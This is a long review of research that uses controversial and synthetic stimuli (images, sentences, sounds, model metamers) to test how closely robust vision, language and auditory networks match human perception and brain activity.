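On the same scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*). Adversarial training therefore protects a model's answer over at most about 5% of that distance.

Suppose we gradually change a photograph of a lion into one of a race car. If a model classifies both photographs correctly, its label must change at some point between them. Adversarial training discourages a change within about 6 units of either photograph, but that leaves about 118 units in between. Two equally robust models could change labels at very different points in that interval. The BigGAN search could find such differences because it did not have to stay close to any photograph.

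Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how widely the images that a network confidently assigns to a class can vary. They altered random noise until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values, the number was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The network therefore confidently classifies a vast range of images as cats even though they look nothing like cats to people.

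Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to classify a smaller set of images confidently, but even the most robust did so for far more images than people would. The comparison probably exaggerates this gap somewhat, partly because it uses photographs to represent what people recognize, although people also recognize cats in drawings and silhouettes, and partly because the searches start from noise that already varies in every direction. Still, the results agree with Reznik and colleagues' explanation that adversarial training leaves much of a network's behaviour unconstrained on images unlike photographs.

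### Robust models can change what people see

Other experiments show that robust models resemble human vision in important ways. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used networks to find small changes to animal photographs that should alter the perceived category. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained to be robust. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories.

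The changes had a maximum length of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs. Random changes of that size hardly affect human recognition. When the changes were generated with a robust network to disrupt recognition, about 90% of people's answers did not name the original animal. When they were generated with that network to make people see a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Targeted changes generated with the ordinary network had no such effect.

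The most effective robust network was trained against changes of length 3, yet its predictions about human perception remained useful at ten times that length. Adversarial training evidently also affects which features the network responds to when changes are larger than those used in training, and people respond to some of the same features.

This is compatible with the tie among the four robust classifiers. When a search uses one robust network to make an image look more like a dog, it adds features that the network associates with dogs. If people rely on some of those features too, they will also see a dog, even if the network responds to many other patterns that people ignore. A search with two networks must make one detect a dog and the other something else, so it favors features on which the networks differ. Reznik and colleagues argue similarly that a partial correspondence between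 people and models can be enough to change human perception, so success in doing so doesn't establish that they share category boundaries.

The steering experiment also found signs of a remaining gap. People typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network trained the same way needed for the same effect. Networks trained with a separate limit on the change to each colour value altered human perception significantly less than networks trained with a limit on the total change. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers were all trained with separate limits, so robust networks trained with a total limit might have done better on their images.

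*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robust network to improve human recognition. The network's logit for the correct class predicted how often people would recognize an image, and altering images to raise that logit made them easier for people to classify. Beginners who practised on a sequence of images selected and enhanced using the network then did better than people who had practised on ordinary images when tested on new, unaltered images of moths, skin lesions and tissue samples. Their accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher.

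Experiments on monkeys provide related evidence. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network to design subtle changes to photographs that would raise the activity of chosen sites in macaque visual cortex. The changes raised activity as intended, and the network predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but it overestimated the size of the effects. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a ResNet-50 with a robust version. The two predicted neural responses to natural images almost equally well, but images designed with the robust version controlled the neurons far more precisely. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of human auditory cortex whose results favour robust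 training.

These findings suggest that adversarial training probably affects how similar models are to human vision. They mostly come from comparing robust models with ordinary ones, or from testing whether a robust model's predictions work at all. The BigGAN images were instead used to compare robust models with one another and with the level of agreement among people, which none of the 21 models reached.

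### What the experiment leaves open

Unlike the face study, this experiment used only one trained instance of each model, because Reznik and colleagues had only one published version of each. If a second, separately trained Swin-L agreed with people much more often on the images that targeted the first, many of the first model's errors would be specific to its training run rather than common to Swin-L networks.

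The experiments also used models that other researchers had trained with different recipes. ResNet-101, for example, had a shorter training schedule than the other three targeted models, so its higher agreement on non-targeted images can't be attributed to its convolutional architecture. All the models came from work on the same definition of robustness, and the results may not hold for models trained under other limits.

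All the images came from BigGAN. A generator that renders lions and race cars differently might lead the search to other disagreements, and one of the four models might match human judgments best on those. Searching with several generators would show whether the tie depends on BigGAN. Reznik and colleagues also suggest testing generative classifiers, which may have more human-like boundaries far from the training photographs. Nobody has yet compared such classifiers with people on controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

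## Controversial sentences and sounds

Researchers have also used controversial sentences and sounds, asking people to choose the more likely of two sentences, or measuring activity in the auditory cortex with a scanner as people listen to the sounds. The results for sounds strongly favoured a robust network over an ordinary one, which at first seems to contradict the tie among robust photograph classifiers.

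### Language models as theories of human judgment

A language model can assign a probability to any sequence of words. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) compares nine such models with people who judged which of two sentences they were more likely to come across in speech or writing. The study used pairs because people's ratings of single sentences tend to depend on which sentences came before. All nine models date from 2020 or earlier, so we can infer little about current systems from their ranking.

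The two simplest models, 2-gram and 3-gram, estimate a word's probability from how often it followed the previous one or two words in a large collection of text. The RNN and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and predict the next word. The other five are transformers. GPT-2 also predicts each word from the ones before it. BERT, RoBERTa and XLM learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and ELECTRA learned to detect words that another network had replaced.

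For a model that reads from left to right, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. With logarithms, the product becomes a sum. For a sentence of eight words,

log p(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word 8 | words 1 to 7)

If each of the eight words had a probability of 1 in 100, their log probabilities would add up to about −37. Models that fill in blanks have no fixed reading order, so for these models Golan and colleagues started with eight blanks, put the words back one at a time in a random order, and added up the log probability of each word as they put it back. They averaged the totals from 100 random orders.

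### Searching through sentences

A search over images can follow the gradient by adjusting each pixel's brightness slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts. Adversarial attacks on text are harder still because people can see any changed word. Attackers therefore use rules meant to preserve the meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms, but these rules often fail. A search for controversial sentences doesn't need such rules because it uses only the two models' outputs.

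Golan and colleagues first looked for controversial pairs among 231,725 eight-word sentences from Reddit. They ranked the sentences by each model's probabilities, which removed differences in calibration. For models A and B, a suitable pair contains one sentence that ranks as low as possible for A but in the upper half for B, and another that does the reverse. An optimization program chose ten sentence pairs for each of the 36 model pairs and used no sentence twice.

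GPT-2 and ELECTRA disagreed about which was likelier, "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" or "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave them log probabilities of −50.7 and −32.3, and ELECTRA gave them −38.5 and −58.3. All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. The experiment tests whether models can predict which sentence people consider likelier, and GPT-2 got this pair wrong. It may not have been wrong about what people write, since both sentences came from real Reddit comments and Vernon Roche is a character in the *Witcher* video games.

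The second method creates new sentences. It starts from a natural sentence *n* and looks for a sentence *s* that solves

minimize log p(*s* | A), subject to log p(*s* | B) ≥ log p(*n* | B)

The new sentence should be as improbable as possible under model A while remaining at least as probable as the original under model B. As in maximum differentiation competition, the search changes one model's output while keeping the other's within a limit. The program picks one of the eight word positions, tries replacements from a vocabulary of 29,157 words, and keeps the one that most lowers the sentence's probability under model A without breaking the limit for model B. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row to improve the sentence. For the slower models, it estimates which replacements are promising and evaluates only those.

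Golan and colleagues started with the sentence "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and searched for changes that lowered GPT-2's probability but not ELECTRA's. The search ended at "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". With the models' roles reversed, it ended at "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". For each pair of models, they generated 100 triplets, each made up of an original sentence and two synthetic ones, and kept ten. They chose the most controversial triplets whose original sentences, taken together, ranged from improbable to probable for each model.

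### What people chose

One hundred native English speakers took part in ten groups of ten, and each group saw its own set of 165 sentence pairs. In twelve of these pairs, one sentence was a scrambled version of the other. Golan and colleagues replaced 21 participants who chose the scrambled version more than once.

On randomly paired Reddit sentences, any two models agreed on which sentence was more likely 84.5% of the time on average. All nine models predicted people's choices better than chance, with no significant differences between them. These pairs alone therefore provided no evidence that GPT-2 was a better theory of human judgment than a table of two-word frequencies.

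| Sentences in the pair | Pairs on which at least nine of ten people agreed | Models significantly below the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Two random natural sentences | 52.2% | None |
| Two controversial natural sentences | 36.6% | BERT, XLM, LSTM, RNN, 3-gram, 2-gram |
| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% | All except GPT-2 |
| A natural sentence and a synthetic one that the model rates at least as probable | 67.6% | All nine |

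On the controversial natural pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa. On pairs of synthetic sentences, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each predicted choices better than the other six models, and the RNN and the two n-gram models scored far below 50%. The synthetic-pair scores count only the pairs that targeted the model being scored, so they must average 50% across models, as the scores of the four robust photograph classifiers did. But the language models' scores varied widely, and GPT-2 outperformed each of the other eight. Its closeness to the noise ceiling depended partly on how weak some of those models were.

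The pairs of natural and synthetic sentences are a harder test of GPT-2. If a model matched human judgment, people would choose the synthetic sentence at least as often as the original whenever the model rated it at least as probable. But people preferred the original, and all nine models predicted their choices worse than chance. GPT-2 was the best of the nine, but comparing it with a 2-gram model, a crude table of word-pair frequencies, was enough to expose its errors. When the search lowered the 2-gram model's probability for a sentence without lowering GPT-2's, people chose the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 trials. For example, GPT-2 gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a log probability of −36.2, slightly above the −36.5 it gave "I always cover for him and make excuses", but all ten people chose the second sentence.

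The models failed at the harder task of recognizing damaged sentences, and each missed some that people rejected. When the search lowered a model's probability for a sentence, people usually agreed that the sentence had become less likely, and no model fell significantly below the noise ceiling on those pairs. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because replacing words in a natural sentence usually makes it worse, whichever model guides the replacement.

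Golan and colleagues also scored every model on all the pairs, using signed-rank cosine similarity to take people's confidence into account. GPT-2 scored highest, followed by RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BERT. All nine models scored significantly below the noise ceiling.

### Why GPT-2 might have won

GPT-2 reads in one direction, so its sentence probabilities follow directly from its training. For the four models that fill in blanks, the probabilities depend on a calculation that Golan and colleagues devised, and a poor calculation could have made good models score poorly. They compared it with a common shortcut, pseudo-log-likelihood, which adds up the log probability of each piece of text given all the other pieces. On random natural sentences, the shortcut predicted people's choices at least as well as theirs.

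They then treated the two calculations as rival models. For each of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, they synthesized 40 pairs of sentences that the two calculations ranked in opposite order, and 30 people judged all 120 pairs. The new calculation matched people's judgments far better. With the shortcut, RoBERTa rated "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub" as much more probable than "In most other high priority packages were affected", and all 30 people disagreed. The shortcut fails because these networks split long, rare words into pieces. Each piece is easy to predict from the rest of its word, so an improbable word barely lowers the sentence's estimated probability.

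This makes the new calculation a reasonable choice, though a better one might raise the four models' scores. GPT-2's lead has other possible explanations. Golan and colleagues suggest that learning only to predict words brings a model closer to human judgment. Their evidence is that RoBERTa did better than BERT, which has the same architecture but also learned to predict whether one sentence follows another. However, RoBERTa also trained for longer and on more text. The nine models differed in training data, size and task, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

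An analysis of the synthetic pairs identifies some of the models' errors. GPT-2 was more likely than people to favour sentences whose words were only weakly related in meaning, while ELECTRA was more likely than people to favour sentences whose words were closely related. Every sentence had eight words, so the experiment reveals little about how well the models handle grammatical links across longer stretches of text.

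### Why natural sounds can't separate two models

Golan and colleagues noted that their results seemed to conflict with a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, in which GPT-2 explained almost all the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. They offered two reasons. First, Schrimpf and colleagues fitted weights that connected the network's internal activity to the brain data, and fitting can pick out the part of a network that resembles the brain even if the network's overall output does not. Second, natural sentences may let a model succeed by using features that are only correlated with the ones that matter to people.

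The second problem also affects research on hearing. In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) point out that different features often vary together across natural stimuli, so a model's features can predict neural responses without causing them. Suppose the high-pitched sounds in a set of recordings are also the ones that change quickly. A model that measures only pitch will then predict the activity of a brain region that responds only to how quickly a sound changes.

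Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, looked for this problem in two versions of one network. Both learned to recognize spoken words against background noise, one through ordinary training and the other through adversarial training with small attacks on the cochleagram. A cochleagram is a picture of a sound's frequencies over time, modeled on the inner ear's processing.

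The brain data came from functional MRI, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, Skrill and colleagues fitted an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a network. They used data from 30 people in two earlier experiments and tested the predictions on natural sounds left out of the fitting. The ordinary and robust networks predicted the responses about equally well. Their predictions also correlated with each other almost as strongly as predictions from a single network fitted twice, on two different sets of sounds. Because the predictions were so similar, comparing them with the brain data could hardly have shown that either network was better.

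### Sounds that decorrelate two models' predictions

The obvious remedy is to design sounds on which the two models disagree, but a scan of the auditory cortex covers hundreds or thousands of voxels, and nobody can play a separate set of sounds for each. Skrill and colleagues therefore optimized a single set of sounds for all the voxels at once. For voxel *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the list of responses that the standard model predicts, one for each sound, and *r*ᵢ the list that the robust model predicts. The program changes the sounds to minimize

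loss = Σᵢ ( cov(*s*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)² + ½[var(*s*ᵢ) − Vᵢ]² + ½[var(*r*ᵢ) − Vᵢ]² )

The covariance, cov(*s*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), is positive if the two models tend to predict high responses to the same sounds, and zero if their predictions are not linearly related. The variance, var, measures how much one model's predictions differ from sound to sound. Skrill and colleagues set the target variance, Vᵢ, to five times the variance for natural sounds.

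The variance terms are needed because identical sounds would also give zero covariance. Both models would predict a constant response to them, so the sounds wouldn't test either model. High variance also produces larger differences in brain activity, which are easier to detect above the scanner's noise. The table shows an invented example with one voxel, four sounds and a variance target of 5.

| Set of sounds | Standard model predicts | Robust model predicts | Covariance | Variance of each | Loss |
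|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| All identical | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Decorrelated | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Decorrelated, higher variance | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Unlike contradictory labels, decorrelated predictions don't make every gain for one model a loss for the other. If two sets of predictions have zero correlation, their correlations with the measured responses, *r*₁ and *r*₂, need only satisfy

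*r*₁² + *r*₂² ≤ 1

The design limits how well the two models can do together, but it doesn't force either to fail. Both could reach 0.7, or both could score 0. If one reaches 0.8, the other can't exceed 0.6.

The synthetic sounds included speech-like sounds, tones that changed in frequency, pulsing noise, and dense clouds of tones. Skrill and colleagues first checked whether the two models' predictions for new listeners would differ on these sounds, using encoding models fitted to 20 people whose data had not been used to synthesize them. In nearly every voxel of each person, and in every voxel of the group average, the two models' predictions correlated less for the synthetic sounds than for natural ones. The predictions also varied somewhat more for the synthetic sounds. This check needed no new scans because it compared the models only with each other.

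### Brain responses to the sounds

Six more people then listened to natural and controversial sounds in a scanner. Skrill and colleagues fitted the encoding models to the listeners' responses to some natural sounds, then predicted their responses to other natural sounds and to the controversial ones. The two networks were again nearly indistinguishable on the natural sounds, but the standard network's accuracy dropped to near zero on the controversial ones. The robust network did slightly better than it had on natural sounds, probably because the controversial sounds produced larger differences in brain activity.

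The follow-up, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), renames the method and confirms the main finding. The robust network predicted responses to the synthetic sounds substantially better in every region tested, but this advantage did not show up at all with natural sounds. Patterns of activity across the cortex also varied along the same few dimensions for natural and synthetic sounds, and the robust encoding model reproduced this organization. The synthetic sounds therefore seem to have engaged the auditory cortex in much the same way as ordinary sounds, which makes it harder to dismiss them as too strange to be relevant.

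The comparison was well controlled, since the two networks differed in their adversarial training and both encoding models had to predict unfamiliar sounds with weights fitted to natural ones. Still, the search was probably easier with the standard network. Small changes to a sound can greatly alter that network's activity, so the program could shift its predictions to almost any value with little effect on what a listener hears. Changing the robust network's predictions would usually require a larger change to the sound. The standard network's near-zero score is therefore better evidence of how badly it can fail than of how often it fails on the sounds people normally encounter.

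### Predicting neurons and controlling them

Vision research has found similar hidden differences. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that image changes too small for people to notice strongly altered the responses predicted by most current encoding models of human vision, even though the models had scored well on ordinary tests. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, an abstract from 2024, reports that adversarial training made visual encoding models more robust but less accurate at predicting brain responses. In Skrill and colleagues' experiments, however, robustness did not reduce prediction accuracy on natural sounds. Whether robustness reduces accuracy may depend on the network, the brain region and the strength of the attacks used in training.

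Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) tested encoding models by using them to control neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. Wang (2025) describes the technique, feature accentuation, in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*. A program starts with an image and changes the features that the encoding model relies on until the model predicts a chosen level of activity for a neuron. Repeating this for several levels produces a series of images that should elicit progressively stronger activity. The researchers then show the images to the animal and check whether the neuron's activity matches the model's predictions.

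The comparison of an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 described earlier used this approach. Prince, Wang and others have since systematically evaluated such models. According to the summary in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), accurately predicting responses to natural images did not guarantee control, and the models' success at control varied greatly.

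Control experiments don't need a rival model during the search, so they can reveal an error that all the candidates share, which a search for disagreement would miss. But each model produces its own images, so two models' scores may differ partly because one set of images was easier to get right.

### Two results on adversarial training

The auditory experiments strongly favoured a robust network over a standard one. The photograph experiment compared four robust classifiers with one another, and none agreed with people more than about half the time on images designed to make the classifiers disagree. These results are compatible because the photograph experiment did not test robust networks against standard ones.

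Suppose an ordinary network gives the human answer to 60% of unfamiliar two-choice questions, two robust networks each give it to 80%, and all three make their errors independently. A robust network will give the human answer when the ordinary one doesn't on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the questions, and the reverse will happen on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The robust network therefore gives the human answer in 73% of their disagreements (32 of every 44). The two robust networks split their disagreements evenly, because each gives the human answer when the other doesn't on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the questions. So even if adversarial training produced the whole improvement from 60% to 80%, comparing two adversarially trained networks would show no difference between them. The 2020 experiment with small photographs fits this account, since both robust networks predicted people's ratings of the controversial images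 better than the ordinary discriminative networks did.

The experiments also measured different things. Skrill and colleagues fitted weights connecting each network to each voxel, while Reznik and colleagues used the classifiers' outputs without fitting. A robust network's features might predict brain activity well even if the network combines them into categories differently from people. The auditory network also trained against attacks limited in total size, whereas the photograph classifiers trained against attacks with a separate limit on each colour value.

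A more direct comparison would use sounds synthesized to decorrelate the predictions of two robust auditory networks with different architectures. One network might predict brain responses much better than the other, even though both had outperformed ordinary networks. Because the predictions would be uncorrelated rather than opposed, both networks could also turn out to predict the responses poorly.

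## Other tests: selected natural stimuli, model metamers and cue conflicts

Golan and colleagues found some of their controversial sentences by searching Reddit instead of writing new ones. Researchers have also selected controversial stimuli from existing photographs. Using natural stimuli helps address the concern that models disagree about synthetic ones only because they are so unlike what people or models normally encounter. Other tests don't involve searching for disagreement between models. Model metamers compare a single model with people, while cue-conflict and blended images combine features of two objects in one picture.

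### Photographs on which classifiers disagree

In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended the 2008 maximum differentiation competition to classifiers, calling their version the maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr, covering 200 of the ImageNet classes, and had eleven classifiers label them all. People then judged only 30 photographs for each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, or 1,650 in total. The number of photographs people must judge depends on the number of classifiers, not on the size of the collection, so the collection can be as large as a computer can process.

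For each pair of classifiers, a program picked the photographs for which the two classifiers' labels were furthest apart in meaning. It measured this distance in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific, by adding the weights of the links on the shortest path between the two labels. A link's weight halves with each level down the hierarchy, so labels that differ at a general level are much further apart. Drake and American coot, two water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while fountain and church are 0.0859 apart. Each classifier also had to give its own label a probability of at least 0.8. Like the minimum in the controversiality score, this threshold excludes photographs about which either classifier is unsure.

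Five graduate students in computer vision judged whether each photograph contained the first classifier's object and whether it contained the second's. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs, and neither was right on 13.6%. Both were right on the other 32.9%, which is possible because a photograph can contain both objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. The classifiers' average accuracy was therefore about 60% (half of 53.5%, plus 32.9%). Unlike in the BigGAN experiment, this average did not have to be 50%.

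Wang and colleagues combined the results from all the pairs into one ranking, which correlated at about 0.9 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy but differed in places. A version of VGG-16 and a ResNet-34, with ImageNet accuracies of 73.36% and 73.31%, placed ninth and eleventh, with the more accurate ResNet-101 between them. PNASNet-5-Large, third by ImageNet accuracy, placed seventh. With only one trained network of each design, a difference of one or two places may mean little. The photographs are more informative than the ranking about the classifiers' errors. Some classifiers confidently detected an object because of what usually surrounds it, such as a toaster in a picture of toasted bread.

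These disagreements are about real photographs, so a strange search procedure can't explain them. A large enough collection would also show how often two classifiers disagree in ordinary use, which a search for synthetic images can't do. However, selection can only find disagreements already in the collection. Models A and B, the two digit classifiers, disagree on fewer than 1% of the MNIST test images, and those few may not include the disagreements that best separate them. Wang and colleagues add that their method gives only relative scores and assumes reasonably good classifiers, so they recommend it as a complement to measuring accuracy.

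### Stimuli that models represent alike

Two models can give a photograph the same label but represent it differently. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted sentences and images by how similarly a group of models represented them. The models' representations matched human brain responses better for stimuli that the models represented similarly than for those they represented differently.

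Simple geometry accounts for part of this difference. Suppose *N* models each predict the brain's responses to a set of stimuli, and any two models' predictions have an average correlation of *c*. The models' average correlation with the measured responses cannot then exceed

√( (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*) / *N* )

For ten models, the limit is 0.95 if *c* is 0.9, but only 0.44 if *c* is 0.1. Ten models that disagree strongly can't all match the brain closely, although one of them might. The limit applies to fixed predictions, and fitting each model to brain data can raise *c* by pulling all the predictions towards the same target. The good match on high-agreement stimuli is more informative, because ten models could represent a stimulus in the same way and all fail to match the brain.

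Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that with this way of sorting, how much models appear to agree about a stimulus depends on the rest of the set. If a set contains one penguin and many vehicles, all the models might place the penguin far from everything else, so they would seem to agree about it. If the set contained other birds instead, the models might disagree about which of them the penguin most resembles.

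Their own method gives each stimulus a score that doesn't depend on the other test stimuli. A model represents each picture as a point in a high-dimensional space, and two models may arrange the points the same way but in different orientations.

1. Using a set of training pictures, a program averages the points from all the models.
2. It rotates or reflects each model's points to fit the average as closely as possible, without changing the distances between them.
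3. It recalculates the average and repeats step 2 until the average hardly changes.
4. It applies the final rotations to new pictures. A new picture's agreement score is the average cosine similarity between its points in every two models, which is 1 if all the points lie in the same direction.

Saha and colleagues tested 21 supervised vision models on 5,000 new pictures. After the program had removed differences in orientation between the models, the researchers took each picture's point in one model and looked for the nearest point in another. For every model, the nearest point belonged to the same picture at least 64% of the time, compared with 0.02% by chance. The models therefore had a lot in common apart from orientation.

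Convolutional networks agreed with one another on much the same pictures as transformers did, and small models on much the same pictures as large ones. Untrained networks gave largely unrelated scores, so the pattern depends on training. Models agreed most about clear, typical examples of a category and least about cluttered, ambiguous or unusual pictures. Agreement was not significantly related to how memorable, nameable or recognizable people found the pictures.

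If models mostly disagree about difficult pictures, the weaker match with brains found in 2024 may come partly from the difficulty rather than from a difference in inductive bias. Controversial stimuli reduce this problem because both models must be confident about them, which they might not be about hard photographs.

### Whether models converge on one representation

The studies of agreement are part of a wider dispute. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that different models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, and that they resemble brains because both have to extract the underlying structure of images, text and sounds efficiently. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks and found that networks with different architectures and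 tasks represent natural images using a shared set of dimensions.

If all good models converge, comparing them may no longer tell neuroscientists which architecture or training makes a model resemble the brain. A session at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN, 2025) brought together supporters and critics of the idea that good models converge. One question on its programme was whether features that models don't share are necessarily unlike the brain's.

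Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they are not. In biology, an organism's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and use. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but it can't see red. Bee and human vision suit different ways of life, so neither is a poor approximation of the other. By analogy, a network's architecture, training data and task determine what it represents, and two systems will share representations only where these constraints overlap.

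On the convergence view, the features that models do not share are mostly noise, with each model wrong in its own way. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences instead. They point out that ordinary vision networks rely more on texture than people do, and that models rarely reach the noise ceiling. These facts show that current models have not fully converged with human vision, but they are weaker evidence about future models, because a supporter of convergence can attribute the gap to too little data or capacity. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not have human representations.

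Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much 162 vision models share. They gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and calculated how similar each model's representations of any two photographs were. They then summarized each model's similarities with 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of photographs *i* and *j* is approximately

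similarity(*i*, *j*) ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ᵢ₅₀*w*ⱼ₅₀

For example, if animals have high values on the first dimension, that dimension makes any two animals more similar. For each of the 8,100 dimensions (162 × 50), Mahner and colleagues found the best match in every other model and averaged the squared cosine similarities. They then corrected the score so that 0 means the dimension reappears no more than expected by chance, and 1 means it reappears exactly in every model.

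The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at only 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached about 64% of the practical maximum. Eighty percent of the models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of scores and one in the bottom quarter.

People then looked at the highest-scoring photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions and reported what the photographs had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions usually grouped objects by meaning. Models with more widely shared dimensions also better predicted human similarity judgments and the activity of neurons in the macaque inferotemporal cortex.

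These results support the convergence view in one respect, since the dimensions that models share with each other seem to be the ones they also share with people and monkeys. But the least shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the most shared ones, so they make up a large part of how each model represents objects. They also may not be noise, even though people saw no pattern in them.

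Architecture, training goal, training data, model size and performance did not explain which dimensions were shared. But all the trained models learned from pictures that people took or chose, which is the kind of overlapping constraint that Bosch and colleagues have in mind. The shared dimensions may therefore come from that constraint rather than from the structure of the world.

Controversial stimuli are relevant to the dispute because they focus on what two models don't share. If every difference is a model's own error, people should agree with each model about equally often, as they did with the robust photograph classifiers. If the differences depend on what a model learned to do, people should consistently agree more with models trained in certain ways, as they did with the face networks and the digit classifiers. A supporter of convergence could reply that these models are simply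 better, and so closer to the common representation. The digit results don't fit this reply well, since Analysis by Synthesis made more errors on test digits than five of its eight rivals.

### Model metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activity as a natural stimulus at some stage of a model, but may otherwise be quite different from it.

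Metamers reveal a model's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the model's response the same. Recognition requires some invariance, since a chair is still a chair under a different light. But a model may also be invariant to changes that matter to people. For example, if a stage only adds the brightness of two pixels, images with brightnesses of 0.3 and 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give 1, so they are metamers for that stage. Later stages can't distinguish them either, because they receive only the sum.

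To make a metamer, a program records the activity that a natural image or sound produces at the chosen stage of the model. It then adjusts random noise by gradient descent until it produces almost the same activity. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activity matched the original's far better than two random natural stimuli match each other, and if the model gave both the same label.

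People then tried to recognize the metamers, choosing among 16 categories for images (chance was about 6%) and 793 words for speech. If a model discards only information that people can also ignore, people should recognize its metamers. They recognized metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals, but did worse at later stages. For all ten standard vision networks, human recognition was near chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognized these metamers as easily as the originals. Results were similar for the two standard speech networks.

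Models trained without labels also failed the test, as did two networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which is known to make networks rely more on shape. Metamers from these two networks were no easier to recognize than those from standard networks, so the networks' preference for texture can't be the main reason that people fail to recognize metamers.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable for both vision and hearing models, while training with random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. People still recognized late-stage metamers less well than natural stimuli. Among 25 adversarially trained vision models, those that best resisted attacks did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. Reznik and colleagues found similar results for robust classifiers. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet,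 an early image classifier. The version with filters that prevent distortions when the network shrinks an image had much more recognizable metamers.

The two tests can give different results because they examine opposite errors. Adversarial examples show that a model responds to changes people don't notice, while bad metamers show that it doesn't respond to changes people do notice. Making a model less sensitive to the first kind of change doesn't necessarily make it more sensitive to the second.

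### Why other models predict human recognition

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to all the other models. Other models usually failed to recognize late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but they recognized those from adversarially trained versions more often. Across 219 stages of the vision models and 144 stages of the auditory models, the metamers that other models recognized were largely the ones that people recognized.

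Suppose a late stage of a model detects ears, fur and a tail but not their positions. Its metamer of a dog might be a jumble of these features. The model would still classify the jumble as a dog, but people would not, and neither would another network that depends on how the parts fit together. If the stage also detected positions, its metamers would have to preserve them, and both people and the other network would be more likely to recognize a dog. Other models' success at recognizing a metamer therefore indicates whether it has kept features that are useful to many recognition systems, including people.

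On this account, the standard networks' worst errors come from invariances specific to each network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these rather than replace them with new ones specific to each network, since other networks recognize an adversarially trained network's metamers better than a standard network's.

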